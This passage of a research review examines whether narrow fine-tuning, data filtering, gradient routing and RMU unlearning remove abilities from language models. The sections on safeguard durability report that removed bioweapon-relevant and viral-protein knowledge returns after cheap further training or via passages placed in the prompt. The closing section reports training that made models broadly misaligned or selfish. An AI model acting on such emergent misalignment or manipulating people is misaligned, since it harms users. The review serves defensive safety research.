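| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Ten of the 12 scores Xiaomi published rose, and only science and creative writing fell. For creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, since none of the specialists wrote better. Xiaomi claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but the results for creative writing and BrowseComp contradict this. The fall in creative writing is small enough that it may be partly due to chance, and the scores don't show whether a different prompt would restore the earlier quality.

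### Training in stages

Wang and colleagues trained one model on several kinds of task in turn, instead of training specialists side by side. After supervised fine-tuning, they used RL to train the model on human preferences, then on exact instruction-following, mathematics, code and finally software repair. The table shows results for a model with 8 billion weights through the first three RL stages.

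| Test | Before RL | After human preferences | After instructions | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| General chat (ArenaHard) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 |

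Training on human preferences lowered the instruction-following score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues think that the reward favoured answers people like over answers that obey every constraint, and that the training prompts resembled those in the test. The next stage raised the score above its earlier level, but it taught instruction following directly, so we can't tell from the recovery whether the original ability had survived.

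General knowledge barely changed, although none of these stages was designed to teach it. The three stages made roughly 2,000 updates with a step size of about 0.000002. By the same rough calculation as for Joshi and colleagues' experiments, no weight could have changed by much more than 0.004, slightly less than the limit for their gentler tool-use run.

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning (RL) makes forgetting less likely because a model keeps producing its old behaviours during training and is still rewarded for those that work. They expect problems when rewards conflict, such as when one stage favours short answers and another favours detailed reasoning. They also removed mathematics and programming problems from the human-preference stage, after finding that the mathematics prompts lowered the model's score on AIME 2025 by 2%. After all five stages, both of their main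 models scored higher than before RL on all 13 tests for which the paper reports the change.

When Yang and colleagues added more kinds of task, some losses returned. Certain training stages shortened the model's reasoning, which made it worse at mathematics. Instruction training lowered chat quality, so they moved it to the beginning. Their new human-preference stage hardly affected instruction following, whereas human-preference training in the earlier project had severely damaged it. The conflict between the two abilities therefore can't be inevitable. The new stage used a different reward model, lasted about 30 steps instead of 800, and included a small KL penalty, any of which could explain the different result.

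Yang and colleagues used distillation to repair the remaining losses, training the model to match its own best earlier versions. The mathematics teacher was the version saved before any RL. When they trained on mathematics prompts alone, the model's AIME 2025 score rose from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher's. Ordinary RL from the same starting point reached 91.0 after 25 steps. If a habit of shorter reasoning had suppressed the ability, that would explain the fast recovery, but nobody measured how long a model without the ability would take to learn it.

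### Changes that standard tests miss

These companies mostly tracked benchmarks they wanted to improve. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that such tests would miss. They used 28 existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They then trained seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on legal or medical material and calculated the percentage change in each score from the original model's.

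After legal training, one 80-billion-weight Qwen model's performance across languages fell by 16.4%, even though its scores on the usual tests rose slightly, by 0.4% for general knowledge and 0.7% for instruction following.

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest changes. The table shows the average change for each family after fine-tuning on legal material. Coverage means how much of the relevant information an answer includes.

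| Ability or habit | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of declines in mathematics and code. Answer length and formatting changed much more, but shorter answers with fewer lists don't show that a model has lost the ability to write long ones. Gemma's tendency to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9%, which some users might prefer. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that not every change is harmful.

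They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. With matched data, DPO reduced scores by an average of 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Using DPO after supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's coverage from 14.1% below the original model's to 4.8% above it. Supervised fine-tuning had probably suppressed the missing detail, although the preferred answers may also have taught the model to include more.

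The experiments covered law and medicine, so they can't show what coding training does to prose. Thede and colleagues also used one training configuration for every model, so the differences between model families may partly reflect how well it suited each of them. Training configuration can affect forgetting: Joshi and colleagues prevented much of it in their own experiments by changing the step size.

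Every remedy that Thede and colleagues tried had a drawback. Averaging the trained weights with the originals, or training fewer added weights with LoRA, reduced both the losses in other abilities and the gains in law. Replacing the legal data with a general instruction dataset preserved some abilities better and others worse. That dataset came from another project and was not made to resemble what these models already wrote, which may explain why replay was more successful elsewhere.

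## Can narrow training be relied on to leave out dangerous abilities?

Some people hope that specialised AI would be safer because it would lack dangerous skills. For example, a system trained only for materials science would be unable to manipulate people or design a weapon. If Drexler were right that cost-sensitive optimisation excludes off-task capabilities, specialised systems would lack these skills without anyone trying to exclude them.

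A developer who specialises a model to save money can ignore any unrelated abilities that remain, but one who does it for safety can't, because someone may try to bring them out. The model's weights must therefore not contain the dangerous ability, and it must also be hard to teach the model that ability. This is a higher standard than erasure, because a model that never learned something may still learn it quickly by drawing on its other abilities.

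### The case for specialised systems

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialised systems mainly on security grounds. General models learn from huge, varied collections of web text, which makes private or maliciously planted material harder to find. They also accept long prompts, which give attackers more opportunity to get around their restrictions.

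The paper also applies the software engineering principle of least privilege, under which each component gets access only to what its job requires. A model that predicts the strength of alloys needs its input data and a computer to run on, but no internet connection or webcam, so attackers who take it over can do less harm. A component with one clearly defined job is also easier to test.

Limiting what a system can reach is sensible, but it doesn't show that the system's weights lack dangerous abilities. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if it offers outside users only a few services, however complex it is inside. By this definition, a general language model behind a website that only answers questions about alloys is specialised, even if it could also write a convincing scam. Restricting access can work while the developer controls the model, but not after the developer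 publishes the weights or an attacker steals them. Even a restricted model can be dangerous if nobody checks its output. The paper gives the example of a model that drafts email replies. If a program sends the drafts automatically, attackers could use the model to spread a spam worm.

### When useful and dangerous abilities overlap

The strongest reason to doubt that narrow training will leave out dangerous abilities is that they may rest on the same skills as useful ones. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give the example of biology, which includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. If a developer removes only text about weapons from the training data, the model may still learn enough from ordinary biology to help make one. Removing all the relevant biology would make the model useless to biologists.

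Materials science has the same problem, because weapons designers also need to know how materials behave. Manipulation may be even harder to separate from useful work, because explaining a result to a confused reader and misleading that reader both require working out what the reader believes.

If a dangerous ability overlaps enough with a useful one, no method can remove the dangerous ability without damaging the useful one. Cloud and colleagues accept this and claim only that a more precise method could do less damage.

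### Accidental losses and deliberate removal

Ordinary training on unrelated data can leave a model's dangerous knowledge almost unchanged. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three general models on 250 million tokens of instructions, after removing the life-science material. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. The models' scores went from 83.2% to 84.0%, from 83.4% to 84.5%, and from 78.9% to 78.8%.

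This training was broad and used small steps, so harsher or narrower training might have lowered the scores. But a lower score can mean that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. The researchers also tried RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text and is meant to preserve them for other text. RMU lowered the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, from 83.2% to 44.1%. The same fine-tuning then raised it to 78.3%, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

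If a method designed to remove knowledge can fail this badly, an unplanned loss of ability is a poor basis for safety. A developer who removes knowledge deliberately at least knows what to test for, and can check whether the removal worked and how easily someone could reverse it.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology related to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, first on general web text and then on a smaller set with more specialised material. In the stricter version, they deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. In the weaker version,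 they used a small classifier to check the documents flagged in the second stage and kept those that seemed harmless, so that stage lost only 5.0% of its documents.

The filters also removed a lot of harmless text. When the classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*). Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

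Scores on WMDP-Bio can overstate what a model has learned, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring out the knowledge either, which suggests that the models had never learned it.

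However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50. Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering hazardous questions well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of the information its training left out, although a person could use the same tool without the model. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences held when the models were given both further training and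 such a passage.

The same approach can separate some closely related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens because a harmless document may contain a few medical sentences. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models did no better than chance on two medical exams and not noticeably worse than unfiltered models on biology questions. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

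Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that were already narrow. Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, and many can also predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These predictions are useful in medicine but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, so even a model trained only on proteins can have a hazardous ability.

The researchers trained such models with and without viral proteins. They measured how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the largest model, with 3 billion weights, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score on them by 0.124 and hardly changed the average for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and some other families were almost unaffected.

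Training on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80. By a standard estimate of training compute, this took less than 0.5% of the amount used in pretraining. The filtered model had never learned the viral proteins, but its knowledge of other proteins probably made the viral ones easy to learn.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text, and a developer who also wants a complete version for trusted researchers has to train a second model. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud and colleagues, tries to avoid both problems by controlling which weights learn from which text. In its simplest form, the update becomes

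new weight = old weight − step size × mask × slope

where the mask is 1 if the weight may learn from the current text and 0 if it may not. Hazardous text updates only a small, designated part of the model, which the developer deletes after training.

Suppose a model gives the right answer about viruses when w₁ + w₂ = 1, and both weights start at 0. Ordinary training raises each to 0.5, so deleting w₂ leaves half the answer. If the mask keeps w₁ at 0, w₂ rises to 1, and deleting it removes the whole answer. The mask can also help with text that nobody labelled as hazardous. Once w₂ is 1, the model already gets such text right, so the slope for w₁ is zero and w₁ stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

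In their largest language model, with 0.7 billion weights, they confined what it learned about 20 virus-related words to one part of the model, then deleted that part. This raised the loss on hazardous biology by 1.69 and the loss on general text by even more, 1.94. A little general training repaired most of the damage. After they also retrained the model on two hazardous documents, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on general text.

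Shilov and colleagues reduced the harm to general ability by masking the updates to the weights themselves and training the model on ordinary text with the removable part switched off. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The resulting model did about as well on general knowledge as a normal model trained with 5% less computation. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the normal model on biology, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

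Researchers measured absorption in a smaller bilingual model by leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each hazardous subject its own removable module, so one training run could produce several versions of a model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to normal. When only half the training data was labelled, the method worked much better than filtering. Their test of whether retraining could restore the removed abilities was mild, using only about half a million tokens.

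These methods all require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues instead tried to move knowledge that a trained model already had. They added eight new experts to each layer, trained them on hazardous text while the original experts trained on ordinary text, then deleted the new ones. They then applied a light round of RMU. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

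| Version | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| The same, after RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| After RMU and ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| The same, but fine-tuned with the new experts temporarily restored | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deletion accounted for only 20 points of the drop. RMU lowered the score by another 30, and ordinary fine-tuning then restored it almost exactly to its level before RMU. This suggests that deletion removed some of the knowledge, while RMU only suppressed more of it. A second model showed the same pattern, but in a third the score did not fully recover.

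The researchers emphasise the 42.8% figure, which a developer can get by keeping the new experts attached during fine-tuning and deleting them afterwards. Someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is a better guide to what happens when outsiders fine-tune it.

General knowledge fell by 5.2 points before fine-tuning. Across the three models, biology and health made up 15% of the general questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, as expected from the argument about overlapping abilities. Removing cybersecurity from the same Qwen model lowered general knowledge by only 1.7 points, so the overlap seems to depend on the subject.

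### Changes in behaviour far from the task

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to its task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used RL to train a model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. The researchers rewarded the model for its own score against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then made more selfish choices in other tests, such as the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money.

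Other researchers found that fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them misaligned on many unrelated tasks. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) suggests that LoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits how the weights can change, may be partly responsible. Under that limit, a model might become generally harmful more easily than it could learn the details of insecure code. The experiments used LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, where the rank is the number of independent patterns that each change to the weights can combine. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. This only partly supports the explanation, because its simplest version predicts the most misalignment at the lowest ranks. Perhaps models with the lowest ranks could not learn the task well enough to become broadly misaligned.

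Like the preference for owls in subliminal learning, these are changes in disposition rather than capability. A general language model can already describe how to keep all the money in the Dictator Game, so it needs no new skill to choose that option more often. A model that becomes more selfish also doesn't have to lose the ability to share. Researchers could check this by instructing the trained model to play generously and the original to play selfishly. If both can follow their instructions, training has changed only the model's default behaviour.

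The distinction may also explain why filtering works better for some dangers than for others. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text are sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can keep out precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but not tendencies that a model can show without such knowledge.

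On this view, the two dangers in the materials-science example need different safeguards. Filtering could keep the system from learning many facts about weapons. Manipulation depends more on a general understanding of people, which the system would pick up from almost any large body of human writing. A badly chosen reward could also make the system more willing to use that understanding to manipulate people.
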